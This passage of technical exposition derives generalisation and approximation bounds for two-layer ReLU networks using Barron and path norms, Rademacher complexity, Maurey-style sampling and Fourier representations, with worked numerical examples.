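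Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, let the charge for input weights be any positive, non-decreasing function $\varphi$ that grows at least as fast as the activation, in the sense that $|\sigma(t)|\le C\varphi(|t|)$. The norm is the smallest value of $\int\varphi(\|w\|_1+|b|)\,d|\mu|$ over all representations. For inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1, every representation satisfies

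$$|f(x)|\le\int|\sigma(w\cdot x+b)|\,d|\mu|\le C\int\varphi(\|w\|_1+|b|)\,d|\mu| ,$$

so a function with norm zero must be zero, and the free constants of the sigmoid example disappear. The choice of $\varphi$ also determines how smooth the functions are. For a sigmoid, $\varphi=1$ charges the output weights alone and allows arbitrarily steep functions. With $\varphi(t)=1+t$ we recover the charge of Li and colleagues, and every function of finite norm has a bounded slope. With $\varphi(t)=(1+t)^k$, all derivatives up to order $k$ are bounded.

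## From a bounded norm to a finite-sample guarantee

In their 2018 paper on a priori estimates, E and colleagues prove that a target with a small norm can be learned from few samples. They first bound the complexity of all networks whose path norm is at most $Q$, and then extend the bound to networks of every norm at once. They then show that some network of moderate norm approximates the target, and compare the trained network with it.

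In the simplest setting, the labels contain no noise, so $y=f^*(x)$, and the target takes values in $[0,1]$. The input coordinates lie in $[-1,1]$, and one of them is always 1, so that $w$ includes the bias. The path norm $\|\theta\|_P$ is the $\ell_1$ version, and $V$ is the target's variation norm in the same convention. The loss is $\frac12(f(x)-y)^2$. Network outputs are clipped to $[0,1]$, which never moves them further from the target.

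### The complexity of a norm ball

Let $\mathcal F_Q$ be the set of two-layer ReLU networks, of any width, with path norm at most $Q$. The claim is that

$$\widehat R_n(\mathcal F_Q)\;\le\;2Q\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}} .$$

Rescale each neuron so that its input weights $u_k=w_k/\|w_k\|_1$ have $\ell_1$ norm 1, and move the factor $\|w_k\|_1$ into the output weight. For any draw of the random signs, swapping the order of the two sums gives

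$$\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i f(x_i)=\sum_{k}a_k\|w_k\|_1\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\,\sigma(u_k\cdot x_i)\;\le\;Q\,\max_{\|u\|_1=1}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\,\sigma(u\cdot x_i)\Big| .$$

The sum over neurons has become the total weight times the correlation of the best single neuron with the signs. A network whose total weight is at most $Q$ therefore correlates best with the signs when it puts all of that weight on that neuron, so the class has exactly the same complexity at width 1 as at width one million. If instead each output weight were limited to at most 1, the sum would grow with the number of neurons.

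We can remove the absolute value by allowing every $u$ with $\|u\|_1\le1$. This includes $u=0$, so the largest value of the sum and the largest value of its negative are both at least zero, and the maximum of the absolute value is at most their total. The signs $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ have the same distribution, so these two largest values have equal expectations, which gives the factor 2.

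The activation comes off by a *contraction* argument, which works for any function whose output changes by no more than its input. Take one example at a time. Hold the signs of all the other examples constant and collect their terms in $A(u)$. The average over $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$ of the largest value of $A(u)+\varepsilon_i\sigma(u\cdot x_i)$ is

$$\tfrac12\sup_{u,v}\big[A(u)+A(v)+\sigma(u\cdot x_i)-\sigma(v\cdot x_i)\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\sup_{u,v}\big[A(u)+A(v)+|u\cdot x_i-v\cdot x_i|\big].$$

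Swapping $u$ and $v$ leaves $A(u)+A(v)$ unchanged, so the absolute value bars on the right can be removed. Without them, the right side is the same average with $u\cdot x_i$ in place of $\sigma(u\cdot x_i)$. After $n$ such replacements, only linear functions remain.

For these, the best $u$ puts all its weight on one coordinate, and

$$\sup_{\|u\|_1\le1}\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,u\cdot x_i=\max_{j\le d}\Big|\sum_i\varepsilon_i x_{ij}\Big| .$$

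This is the largest of $2d$ random sums, one for each coordinate and each overall sign. Each sum $S$ has $n$ randomly signed terms of size at most 1, so $\mathbb E\,e^{tS}\le e^{t^2n/2}$ for any $t>0$. The expected maximum is therefore at most $\ln(2d)/t+tn/2$, and choosing $t=\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$ makes this bound $\sqrt{2n\ln(2d)}$. Dividing by $n$ and multiplying by $2Q$ completes the proof.

The bound depends on the dimension only through a logarithm, so going from 100 to 10,000 coordinates raises it by 37%. E and Wojtowytsch (2020) note in *A Priori Estimates for Classification Problems Using Neural Networks* that using Euclidean norms for both weights and inputs removes the logarithm. The linear step then needs only the expected length of $\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i$, which is at most $\sqrt n$ times the length of the longest input. In their paper on Barron space, E and colleagues prove the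 $\ell_1$ bound for all functions of variation norm at most $Q$, including those that need infinitely many neurons.

A second use of contraction carries the bound from network outputs to losses. Suppose the loss changes by at most $A$ times the change in the prediction and lies between 0 and $B$. The theorem on Rademacher complexity from the opening section then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

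$$\sup_{\|\theta\|_P\le Q}\big|L(\theta)-\widehat L(\theta)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac2n}\,\Big(4AQ\sqrt{\ln(2d)}+B\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}\Big).$$

In the setting above, $A=1$ and $B=\frac12$.

### Norms known only after training

This inequality holds for a value of $Q$ that does not depend on the data, but the norm of a trained network depends on the data. Choosing $Q$ after training to match that norm would be the same kind of mistake as judging a predictor by its training error.

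The remedy is to apply the inequality for every whole number $Q=1,2,3,\dots$ and divide the permitted failure probability among them. E and colleagues give the share $\delta/(cQ^2)$ to each $Q$, where $c=\sum_{l\ge1} 1/l^2\approx1.64$, so the shares add up to $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ all the inequalities then hold together. Any network can use the one for its own path norm rounded up, which is at most $\|\theta\|_P+1$. The result is the a posteriori bound: for all networks at once,

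$$\big|L(\theta)-\widehat L(\theta)\big|\;\le\;4A\big(\|\theta\|_P+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}+B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\!\big(2c(\|\theta\|_P+1)^2/\delta\big)}{n}} .$$

Not knowing the norm in advance loosens the bound slightly. For a network of path norm 10 and $\delta=0.05$, the first term is 1.1 times as large as it would be for a single $Q$, and the second is 1.56 times as large.

*Learning the mapping $\mathbf{x}\mapsto \sum_{i=1}^d x_i^2$* (2020) turns the bound into a sample count. Guaranteeing a gap of at most $\epsilon$ requires about $\|\theta\|_P^2/\epsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the norm quadruples the count. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether trained networks have norms small enough for this to be useful.

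### Sampling a network from the representation

The target itself has not entered the argument yet. It does so through a representation

$$f^*(x)=\mathbb E_{w\sim\pi}\big[a(w)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big],\qquad \|w\|_1=1 ,$$

which may involve infinitely many neurons. Draw $m$ neurons independently from $\pi$ and average them:

$$\tilde f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a(w_j)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

At each input this is a mean of $m$ independent numbers whose expectation is $f^*(x)$, so its expected squared error is the variance of one of them divided by $m$. Let $h(x)=a(w)\sigma(w\cdot x)$ be the contribution of one random neuron. The usual identity for a variance, which *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses at this step, gives

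$$\mathbb E\,\big(\tilde f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2=\frac{\mathbb E\,h(x)^2-\mathbb E\,f^*(x)^2}{m}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E_\pi\,a(w)^2}{m},$$

where the expectations on the left and in the middle run over both the neurons and the inputs. The inequality drops the negative term and uses $|\sigma(w\cdot x)|\le1$. For ReLU neurons, some representation achieves $\mathbb E_\pi a^2=V^2$. Averaged over draws, the mean squared error is then at most $V^2/m$.

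Some draw must do at least as well as the average. That isn't enough, because the draw with the small error might have a large path norm, and the final comparison needs both to be small. The path norm of a draw is $\frac1m\sum_j|a(w_j)|$, with an expected value of at most $V$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds three times its mean with probability at most $\frac13$ and twice its mean with probability at most $\frac12$. At least one draw in six therefore avoids both. This is how E and colleagues prove the approximation result quoted in the previous section, that some network $\tilde\theta$ of width $m$ has

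$$\mathbb E\,\big(f(x;\tilde\theta)-f^*(x)\big)^2\le\frac{3V^2}{m},\qquad \|\tilde\theta\|_P\le 2V .$$

This is a version of Maurey's lemma that also controls the weights. For $V=5$ and a thousand neurons, it guarantees a mean squared error of at most 0.075 with a path norm of at most 10.

The factors 3 and 2 can be avoided if $\pi$ samples each neuron in proportion to its share of the total weight, as in the previous section. Then $|a(w)|=V$ for every neuron, so every draw has path norm exactly $V$. Only the error varies, so it is enough to choose a draw whose error is at most the average. E and Wojtowytsch state the result with these better bounds, $V^2/m$ and $V$. They also bound the error at every input, rather than on average, by $V\sqrt{(d+1)/m}$.

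The network $\tilde\theta$ is an inexact certificate in the sense of the opening section, and the proof compares the trained network with it.

### Comparing the trained network with the sampled one

Suppose that training minimises the penalised loss

$$J_\lambda(\theta)=\widehat L(\theta)+\lambda\big(\|\theta\|_P+1\big),\qquad \lambda\ge\lambda_n=4\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}} ,$$

over all networks of width $m$, and let $\hat\theta$ be a minimiser. (The 1 only shortens the proof.) The value $\lambda_n$ is the coefficient of $\|\theta\|_P+1$ in the a posteriori bound, so the penalty is at least as large as the part of the generalisation gap that grows with the norm. Write $r(\theta)$ for the remaining, logarithmic term of that bound. Then

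$$\begin{aligned}
L(\hat\theta)&\le\widehat L(\hat\theta)+\lambda_n\big(\|\hat\theta\|_P+1\big)+r(\hat\theta)\\
&\le J_\lambda(\hat\theta)+r(\hat\theta)\\
&\le J_\lambda(\tilde\theta)+r(\hat\theta)\\
&\le L(\tilde\theta)+(\lambda+\lambda_n)\big(\|\tilde\theta\|_P+1\big)+r(\tilde\theta)+r(\hat\theta).
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the a posteriori bound for the trained network. The next holds because $\lambda\ge\lambda_n$. The third holds because $\hat\theta$ minimises $J_\lambda$ and $\tilde\theta$ is one of the candidates. The last is the a posteriori bound again, now for the sampled network and in the other direction. (Since $\tilde\theta$ does not depend on the training data, an ordinary law of large numbers would also do there.)

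Everything on the right except $r(\hat\theta)$ now depends on the target. The loss is half the squared error, so $L(\tilde\theta)\le 3V^2/(2m)$. With $\hat V=\max(1,V)$, the middle term is at most $6\lambda\hat V$. The norm of $\hat\theta$ remains in $r(\hat\theta)$, but only inside a logarithm, so a crude bound on it is enough. Since $\lambda(\|\hat\theta\|_P+1)\le J_\lambda(\hat\theta)\le J_\lambda(\tilde\theta)$,

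$$\|\hat\theta\|_P\;\le\;\frac{L(\tilde\theta)}{\lambda}+8\hat V+\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln(2c/\delta)} .$$

Putting these together, E and colleagues arrive at their a priori theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, every minimiser of $J_\lambda$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\big(f(x;\hat\theta)-f^*(x)\big)^2\;\lesssim\;\underbrace{\frac{V^2}{m}}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\lambda\hat V}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\hat V+\sqrt{\ln(n/\delta)}\Big)}_{\text{confidence}} ,$$

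where $\lesssim$ hides a universal constant.

The approximation term is the error of the sampled network, and it is the only term that contains the width. The estimation term is the error due to learning from a finite sample, and it is of order $\hat V\sqrt{\ln(2d)/n}$ when $\lambda=\lambda_n$. The confidence term accounts for unlucky samples, and its $\hat V/\sqrt n$ part is no larger than the estimation term. About $V^2/\epsilon$ neurons and $\hat V^2\ln(2d)/\epsilon^2$ examples are therefore enough to reach a mean squared error of $\epsilon$, ignoring constants and the dependence on $\delta$ and $\ln n$.

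Adding neurons beyond that number does not worsen the guarantee, whereas Barron's 1994 risk bound for targets of bounded norm, which has order $1/m+(md\ln n)/n$, eventually grows with the width $m$. With $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, Barron's bound is smallest at a width of three neurons, where it is about 0.6.

### What the comparison requires of training

The third line of the chain, $J_\lambda(\hat\theta)\le J_\lambda(\tilde\theta)$, is the only one that concerns the training procedure. It requires the trained network's penalised loss to be no higher than the sampled network's, so training need not reach an exact global minimum. If training stops with a penalised loss $\eta$ above the sampled network's, the bound on the risk increases by $\eta$. At a poor local minimum, $\eta$ is large and the theorem is useless. The proof does not show that gradient descent makes $\eta$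 small, a problem discussed in a separate section below.

The penalty absorbs the term $\lambda_n(\|\hat\theta\|_P+1)$ on the second line and limits the norm of the solution. Without a penalty, a network can fit the data perfectly with an enormous norm, which makes the first line vacuous. *Learning the mapping $\mathbf{x}\mapsto \sum_{i=1}^d x_i^2$* points out that the bound on $\|\hat\theta\|_P$ contains $L(\tilde\theta)/\lambda$, which grows without bound as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $\lambda=\lambda_n$ and at least $V\sqrt n$ neurons, this quotient is smaller than $V$, and the norm of the solution is at most about nine times $\hat V$, plus a small confidence term.

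A hard constraint would also work. If training minimises $\widehat L$ over networks with path norm at most $2V$, the sampled network is again a candidate, and the trained network's risk exceeds $L(\tilde\theta)$ by at most twice the bound on the gap. But setting the constraint requires knowing $V$, whereas $\lambda_n$ depends only on $d$ and $n$.

The comparison also works for weight decay, which acts as a Euclidean path-norm penalty. Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023), in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, prove an a priori theorem for it. They leave the biases unpenalised, do not clip the outputs, and allow unbounded inputs whose lengths have Gaussian-like tails with parameter $s^2$. If $V$ now denotes the Euclidean norm without biases, the mean squared error is at most a constant times

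$$\frac{V^2}{m}\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2+V^2\big(\mathbb E\|x\|+s^2\big)\frac{\ln n}{\sqrt n}+\lambda V$$

with probability at least $1-1/n^2$, up to terms of higher order. The greater generality costs a factor of $\ln n$, and the norm enters the estimation term squared. The squared loss without clipping becomes steeper as predictions grow, so a larger norm increases both the complexity of the class and the slope of the loss.

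Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, apply the same ingredients to an objective that also penalises sensitivity to small adversarial changes in the input. They prove that its minimisers converge to a particular optimal classifier, and that approximate minimisers do too if the gap between their objective value and the minimum vanishes faster than the weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$. The gap must vanish faster because, in the comparison argument, a gap of $\eta$ allows up to $\eta/\lambda$ of extra norm. Their theorem allows $\lambda=n^{-1/3}$, for example, which is 0.01 for a million examples, so training would have to end with the objective much less than 0.01 above its minimum.

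### Noisy labels

Now let $y=f^*(x)+\xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has mean zero and tails like those of a Gaussian. The comparison survives, but the Rademacher theorem no longer applies directly, because a rare large $\xi$ can make the loss arbitrarily large. E and colleagues therefore cap the loss at $B_n^2/2$, with $B_n$ growing like $\ln n$. The capped loss has slope at most $B_n$. Capping changes the population risk by at most a constant over $\sqrt n$, since noise large enough to reach the cap is so rare. They also multiply the penalty by $B_n$. The resulting bound is

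$$\frac{V^2}{m}+\lambda B_n\hat V+\frac{B_n^2}{\sqrt n}\Big(\hat V+\sqrt{\ln(n/\delta)}\Big)+\frac{B_n^2}{\sqrt n}\left(C_\xi+\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E\,\xi^2}{\sqrt n\,\lambda}}\right)$$

up to a constant factor, where $C_\xi$ depends only on the tails of the noise. With $\lambda=\lambda_n$ the product $\sqrt n\,\lambda$ is at least a constant, so noise of this kind costs only logarithmic factors.

The proof now gives a weaker bound on the trained network's norm. The bound on $\|\hat\theta\|_P$ contains $L(\tilde\theta)/\lambda$, and $L(\tilde\theta)$ now includes the noise variance, which remains however wide the network is. The quotient therefore grows like $\sqrt n$. This has little effect on the risk bound, where the quotient appears inside a logarithm, but a norm bound this large doesn't show that the solution's norm is comparable to the target's. Doubling the penalty would fix this. By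 the a posteriori bound, the training loss of $\hat\theta$ can fall below the noise level by at most about half the doubled penalty. The noise then cancels from both sides of the comparison, and the other half of the penalty still limits the norm.

In *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, Li, Liu and Shi (2026) keep the ordinary squared loss and clip the trained network's predictions instead. Their finer analysis of the noise also gives rates faster than $1/\sqrt n$ (see the discussion of tightness below).

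### Classification and margins

For labels 0 and 1 the conditional mean is the probability of a 1, $f^*(x)=\mathbb P(y=1\mid x)$, and a natural classifier answers 1 whenever $f(x;\hat\theta)\ge\frac12$. Where this answer differs from the best one, the two functions lie on opposite sides of $\frac12$, and the additional probability of error is $|2f^*(x)-1|\le2\,|f(x;\hat\theta)-f^*(x)|$. Averaging over inputs and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the excess error rate is at most twice the root mean squared error. E and colleagues thus obtain a bound of order

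$$\frac{V}{\sqrt m}+\sqrt{\hat V}\;\frac{\ln^{1/4}(d)+\ln^{1/4}(n/\delta)}{n^{1/4}} .$$

Because of the square root, halving the second term takes sixteen times as many examples. The guarantee also requires more than classification needs, because $f^*$ itself must have a small norm, even in regions where all that matters is whether it is above or below $\frac12$.

E and Wojtowytsch require only a function whose sign matches the label and whose value stays away from zero. Let the labels be $\pm1$, and let $Q$ be the smallest norm of any function $h$ whose *margin* $y\,h(x)$ is at least 1 for almost all data. Dividing a function with norm 50 and margin 10 everywhere by 10 gives a function with norm 5 and margin 1, so only the ratio of norm to margin is meaningful. A classifier's norm therefore can't be used to bound the number of samples needed unless its margin is also reported.

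A finite $Q$ requires a gap between the two classes. A function with $y\,h(x)\ge1$ changes by at least 2 from one class to the other, and its slope is at most its norm, so classes at Euclidean distance $\Delta$ force $Q\ge2/\Delta$. If a flat slab of width $\Delta$ separates them, perpendicular to the first coordinate, one neuron achieves this:

$$h(x)=\frac2\Delta\,\sigma\!\Big(x_1+\frac\Delta2\Big)-1$$

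is $-1$ up to one face of the slab and at least 1 from the other face on. Its norm is $2/\Delta$ without the bias and the constant, and $2/\Delta+2$ with them. For two classes on concentric spheres a distance $\Delta$ apart, the function $\|x\|_2$ from the previous section gives a norm of order $\sqrt d/\Delta$.

In the worst case, $Q$ grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. E and Wojtowytsch prove this by using the Rademacher bound to derive a lower bound on $Q$. Let the data points be the $N=(2/\Delta+1)^d$ nodes of a grid with spacing $\Delta$ in the cube $[-1,1]^d$. If functions of norm $Q$ could separate every labelling of these points with margin 1, then after clipping to $[-1,1]$ they would match every pattern of signs, and their Rademacher complexity would be 1. But this complexity is at most a constant times $Q\sqrt{\ln(d)/N}$, so some labelling requires $Q$ to be at least about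 $\sqrt N$, up to a logarithmic factor. For $\Delta=\frac12$ and $d=20$, $\sqrt N$ is about 9.8 million.

With $Q$ in place of $V$, the comparison argument works for the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-y\,h(x))$, which is zero once the margin reaches 1. Take inputs in $[-1,1]^d$ and a path-norm penalty with coefficient $1/\sqrt m$. Sampling from the best $h$ produces a network of norm at most $Q$ whose average hinge loss on the training data is at most $Q/\sqrt m$. Its penalised loss is at most $2Q/\sqrt m$, so that of the minimiser is too, and the minimiser's norm cannot exceed $2Q$. This holds for practically every sample, so there is no need for a union over different norms. Every misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, and hence

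$$\mathbb P\big(\text{error}\big)\;\lesssim\;\frac{Q}{\sqrt m}+Q\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{n}}+Q\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The number of examples needed for an error rate of $\epsilon$ is of order $Q^2\ln(d)/\epsilon^2$, whereas the earlier bound grew as $1/\epsilon^4$. This improvement depends on the classes being separated, so that a perfect classifier exists. Penalising the square of the norm lowers the width term further, to order $Q^2/m$.

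Without a penalty, the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-y\,h(x)})$, which is more common in practice, has no minimiser on separated classes, because scaling up a correct classifier always lowers it. The proof compares the trained network with a scaled copy $\mu h$ of the good classifier. A larger $\mu$ lowers the loss to about $e^{-\mu}$ but raises the penalty in proportion to $\mu$, and the value that best balances the two is of order $\ln(\sqrt m/Q)$. The hinge-loss bound then holds for the logistic loss with an additional factor of this order.

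### Interpolation with the smallest norm

In practice, networks often fit their training data exactly, but a minimiser of a penalised loss usually doesn't. *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (E, Ma and Wu, 2019) analyses the network with the smallest path norm among those of width $m$ that reproduce every training label.

Here the comparison network must also interpolate the training data. The sampled network has small errors on the training points, so the proof adds a second network to cancel them. A sampled network with $m_1$ neurons has path norm at most $2V$ and leaves a vector of $n$ residuals with length at most $V\sqrt{3n/m_1}$. To build the second network, the proof draws many neurons at random from the uniform distribution and solves for the output weights that cancel these residuals. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest eigenvalue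 of the matrix with entries $k_\pi(x_i,x_j)$, where $k_\pi$ is the kernel of that distribution and the $x_i$ are the training inputs. With enough neurons, the second network has path norm at most $\sqrt{2/\kappa}$ times the length of the residual vector, which is at most $V$ when $m_1\ge6n/\kappa$.

The two networks together fit the data with path norm at most $3V$, so the interpolating network of smallest norm satisfies $\|\hat\theta\|_P\le3V$. The Rademacher bound for $Q=3V$ then gives

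$$L(\hat\theta)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V^2+1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sqrt{\ln(2d)}+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}\Big).$$

The norm appears squared because the outputs are not clipped. As in the penalised case, the minimisation need not be exact. A bound of the same form holds for any interpolating network whose norm is a moderate multiple of $V$.

The width condition is severe. The theorem assumes

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{8n^2\ln(2n^2)}{\kappa^2},$$

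and since $\kappa$ is never more than 1 here, a thousand training examples call for at least 116 million neurons. If two inputs nearly coincide, $\kappa$ is close to zero and the requirement is far larger still. The condition is sufficient, and much narrower networks may well behave in the same way, but the proof does not cover them.

This argument requires clean labels. Noise with standard deviation $s$ adds about $s\sqrt n$ to the length of the residual vector, and widening the sampled network does not reduce it. The bound on the correction's norm then grows like $s\sqrt{2n/\kappa}$, so a risk bound proportional to the squared norm divided by $\sqrt n$ increases with the sample size. E and colleagues expect noise to make the results worse, although they cite work on kernel regression in which interpolating noisy labels does little harm in high dimensions.

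Interpolation is also the limit of penalised training as the penalty vanishes. Park and colleagues let $\lambda$ go to zero more slowly than both $1/m$ and $\ln(n)/\sqrt n$. The penalised minimisers then approach functions that equal the target wherever there are data and have the smallest norm among all functions that do so. The convergence extends to regions without data, but the limit there need not be unique because several functions may share the smallest norm.

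### Size in place of norm

Some guarantees refer to the size of a network that can represent the target instead of its norm. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, consider two classes at a positive distance from each other and networks whose parameters all lie between $-1$ and 1. Suppose that some network of width $W_0$ has margin at least $c$ on practically all data. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network of width $W\ge W_0+1$ that minimises the logistic loss on $n$ examples has accuracy at least

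$$1-O\!\left(\frac{W_0}{cW}+\frac{d\,(W_0+c)\sqrt{\ln(4d)}}{c\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

for ReLU neurons. As in the a priori theorem, the trained width $W$ appears only in a term that shrinks as it grows. The result tolerates imperfect training: a training loss of $q$ times the minimum multiplies the first term by $q$ and leaves the others alone.

This theorem has no penalty, but its limits on the parameters serve the same purpose by capping the path norm of a width-$W$ network at about $Wd$. The margin also grows with the width, because a wide network can contain about $W/W_0$ copies of the small one, and their outputs add up to a margin of about $cW/W_0$. Minimising the logistic loss gives most training examples a margin of that order. The ratio of norm to margin is then about $W_0d/c$, which does not depend on $W$.

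The norm-based theory gives the same ratio. A network of width $W_0$ with parameters between $-1$ and 1 has path norm at most $W_0(d+1)$, and dividing its output by $c$ gives it margin 1. So $Q$ is at most about $W_0d/c$, and the hinge-loss bound requires $Q^2\ln(d)/\epsilon^2$ examples for an error rate of $\epsilon$, which is the order that Yu and colleagues find. For ten neurons with margin 1 on 100 coordinates, their count is about 700 million examples for an error rate of 0.1, ignoring constants. They also prove that some distributions require a number of examples proportional to $W_0$, which is well below the $W_0^2$ in the guarantee.

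Counting neurons is convenient when we know a small network for the task but haven't added up its weights. It is less precise when the output weights differ, because a neuron with output weight 0.001 counts as much as one with output weight 1. It also assumes that every neuron uses all $d$ inputs. For a single neuron that depends on one coordinate out of 10,000, the estimate $W_0d/c$ is 10,000 times the actual ratio of norm to margin, and the estimated number of examples is 100 million times too large.

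## Finding a representation for a given target

The guarantees above take the target's norm $V$ as given. To apply them to a particular target, we need a number for $V$. The norm of any explicit representation is an upper bound on $V$, even if another representation has a smaller norm. Derivatives and Fourier transforms give representations of smooth targets. Rougher targets may have no exact representation of finite norm, and then we have to approximate them. For a simple discrete target, we can choose the neurons by hand.

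### One dimension

For a twice differentiable function on $[-1,1]$, Taylor's formula is already a representation by ReLU neurons, as Bach (2026), in *Adaptivity in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, points out:

$$f(x)=f(-1)+f'(-1)\,(x+1)+\int_{-1}^{1} f''(b)\,\sigma(x-b)\,db .$$

The neuron with its kink at $b$ has output weight $f''(b)$, so the integral has total weight $\int|f''|$. The function $x+1$ is also a neuron on this interval and adds $|f'(-1)|$ to the total weight.

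The starting point matters. For $f(x)=x^2$, the formula gives a total weight of $4+2=6$. Expanding around 0 instead, with forward neurons to the right and backward neurons to the left, gives

$$x^2=\int_0^1 2\,\big[\sigma(x-b)+\sigma(-x-b)\big]\,db ,$$

which has total weight 4, because the slope at 0 is zero and there is no linear part.

The same weights work in any number of dimensions if the target varies in only one direction. If $f(x)=g(v\cdot x)$ with $\|v\|=1$, we replace $x$ by $v\cdot x$ in every neuron. The input weights still have length 1, so the norm of $f$ is at most that of $g$.

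### The Fourier construction

Most functions of several variables vary in many directions, but a Fourier integral splits them into waves that each vary in one:

$$f(x)=\int e^{i\omega\cdot x}\,\hat f(\omega)\,d\omega .$$

We can therefore represent each wave by neurons and add up the results. Klusowski and Barron (2016), in *Approximation by Combinations of ReLU and Squared ReLU Ridge Functions*, carry this out for inputs with coordinates between $-1$ and 1. They start from an identity for a single variable $z$ with $|z|\le c$:

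$$e^{iz}-iz-1=-\int_0^c\big[\sigma(z-u)\,e^{iu}+\sigma(-z-u)\,e^{-iu}\big]\,du .$$

This formula is again the expansion around 0. The weights come from the second derivative of $e^{iz}$, which is $-e^{iz}$, and $1+iz$ is the constant and linear part. For $z>0$, only the neurons $\sigma(z-u)$ with $u<z$ are active, and the formula follows from integrating by parts twice.

Now put $z=\omega\cdot x$ and $c=\|\omega\|_1$, which is the largest value that $|\omega\cdot x|$ can take. Write $\alpha=\omega/\|\omega\|_1$ for the normalised direction and substitute $u=\|\omega\|_1t$. Then

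$$e^{i\omega\cdot x}-i\omega\cdot x-1=-\|\omega\|_1^2\int_0^1\big[\sigma(\alpha\cdot x-t)\,e^{i\|\omega\|_1t}+\sigma(-\alpha\cdot x-t)\,e^{-i\|\omega\|_1t}\big]\,dt .$$

One factor of $\|\omega\|_1$ comes from the change of variable, and the other comes from rescaling the neurons so that their input weights have $\ell_1$ norm 1. (A threshold unit has no scale to pull out. This is why Barron's 1993 quantity $C_f$, which concerns sigmoids that imitate thresholds, contains only one power of the frequency.)

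It remains to multiply by $\hat f(\omega)=|\hat f(\omega)|\,e^{i\beta(\omega)}$, integrate over all frequencies and take the real part. The result is an exact representation of $f(x)-f(0)-\nabla f(0)\cdot x$ in which the neuron $\sigma(\alpha\cdot x-t)$ has weight

$$-\cos\big(\|\omega\|_1t+\beta(\omega)\big)\,\|\omega\|_1^2\,|\hat f(\omega)| ,$$

and its mirror image $\sigma(-\alpha\cdot x-t)$ has the same weight with $-\beta$ in place of $\beta$. Cosines are at most 1 in absolute value, so the total weight is at most

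$$2\int\|\omega\|_1^2\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

Klusowski and Barron leave the constant and linear parts outside the network. To include them, along with all the biases, we add up three contributions. The constant requires one neuron with bias 1 and no input weights, which adds $|f(0)|\le\int|\hat f|$. The linear part requires two neurons, which add $2\|\nabla f(0)\|_1\le2\int\|\omega\|_1|\hat f|$. Counting the bias $t$ raises the norm of each remaining neuron from 1 to $1+t$, which averages $\frac32$. In the convention of the sampling bounds we therefore have

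$$V\;\le\;\int\big(1+2\|\omega\|_1+3\|\omega\|_1^2\big)\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

The *spectral Barron norm* is the integral $\int(1+\|\omega\|)^s|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega$ for some $s>0$. This notation follows Ma and Yang (2026), *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, which uses Euclidean length for $\|\omega\|$ and a Fourier transform that measures frequency in full cycles. The right-hand side above is at most three times this norm when $s=2$ and $\|\omega\|$ is the $\ell_1$ length instead.

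To obtain a network of finite width, we can sample neurons from this representation as in the previous section. Klusowski and Barron sample more carefully. They divide the neurons into groups of nearly identical ones and draw from each group in proportion to its share of the weight, so that chance affects only the small differences within a group. With $m$ neurons, the error at every input is then at most a constant times

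$$\sqrt{d+\ln m}\;\,m^{-1/2-1/d}\int\|\omega\|_1^2\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

The improvement over $m^{-1/2}$ is large for $d=3$, where the exponent is $-0.83$, but negligible for $d=100$, where it is $-0.51$.

### How the norm grows with frequency

The function $\cos(\omega\cdot x)$ is the sum of two waves with frequencies $\omega$ and $-\omega$, each with weight $\frac12$. We allow point masses in $\hat f$, as Barron did, so the integral of $\|\omega\|_1^2|\hat f|$ is $\|\omega\|_1^2$.

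In one dimension we can compare this with the exact norm. When $\omega$ is a multiple of $\pi$, the slope of $\cos(\omega x)$ is zero at both ends of $[-1,1]$, so no linear part is needed, and without biases

$$\|\cos(\omega x)\|_V=\int_{-1}^1\omega^2\,|\cos(\omega x)|\,dx=\frac{4\omega^2}{\pi}\approx1.27\,\omega^2 .$$

The Fourier bound of $2\omega^2$ is too large by a factor of only $\pi/2$. The norm of $\cos(\pi x)$ is about 12.6, and that of $\cos(10\pi x)$ is about 1,257. The number of examples the guarantee requires grows with the square of the norm, so multiplying the frequency by 10 multiplies that number by 10,000.

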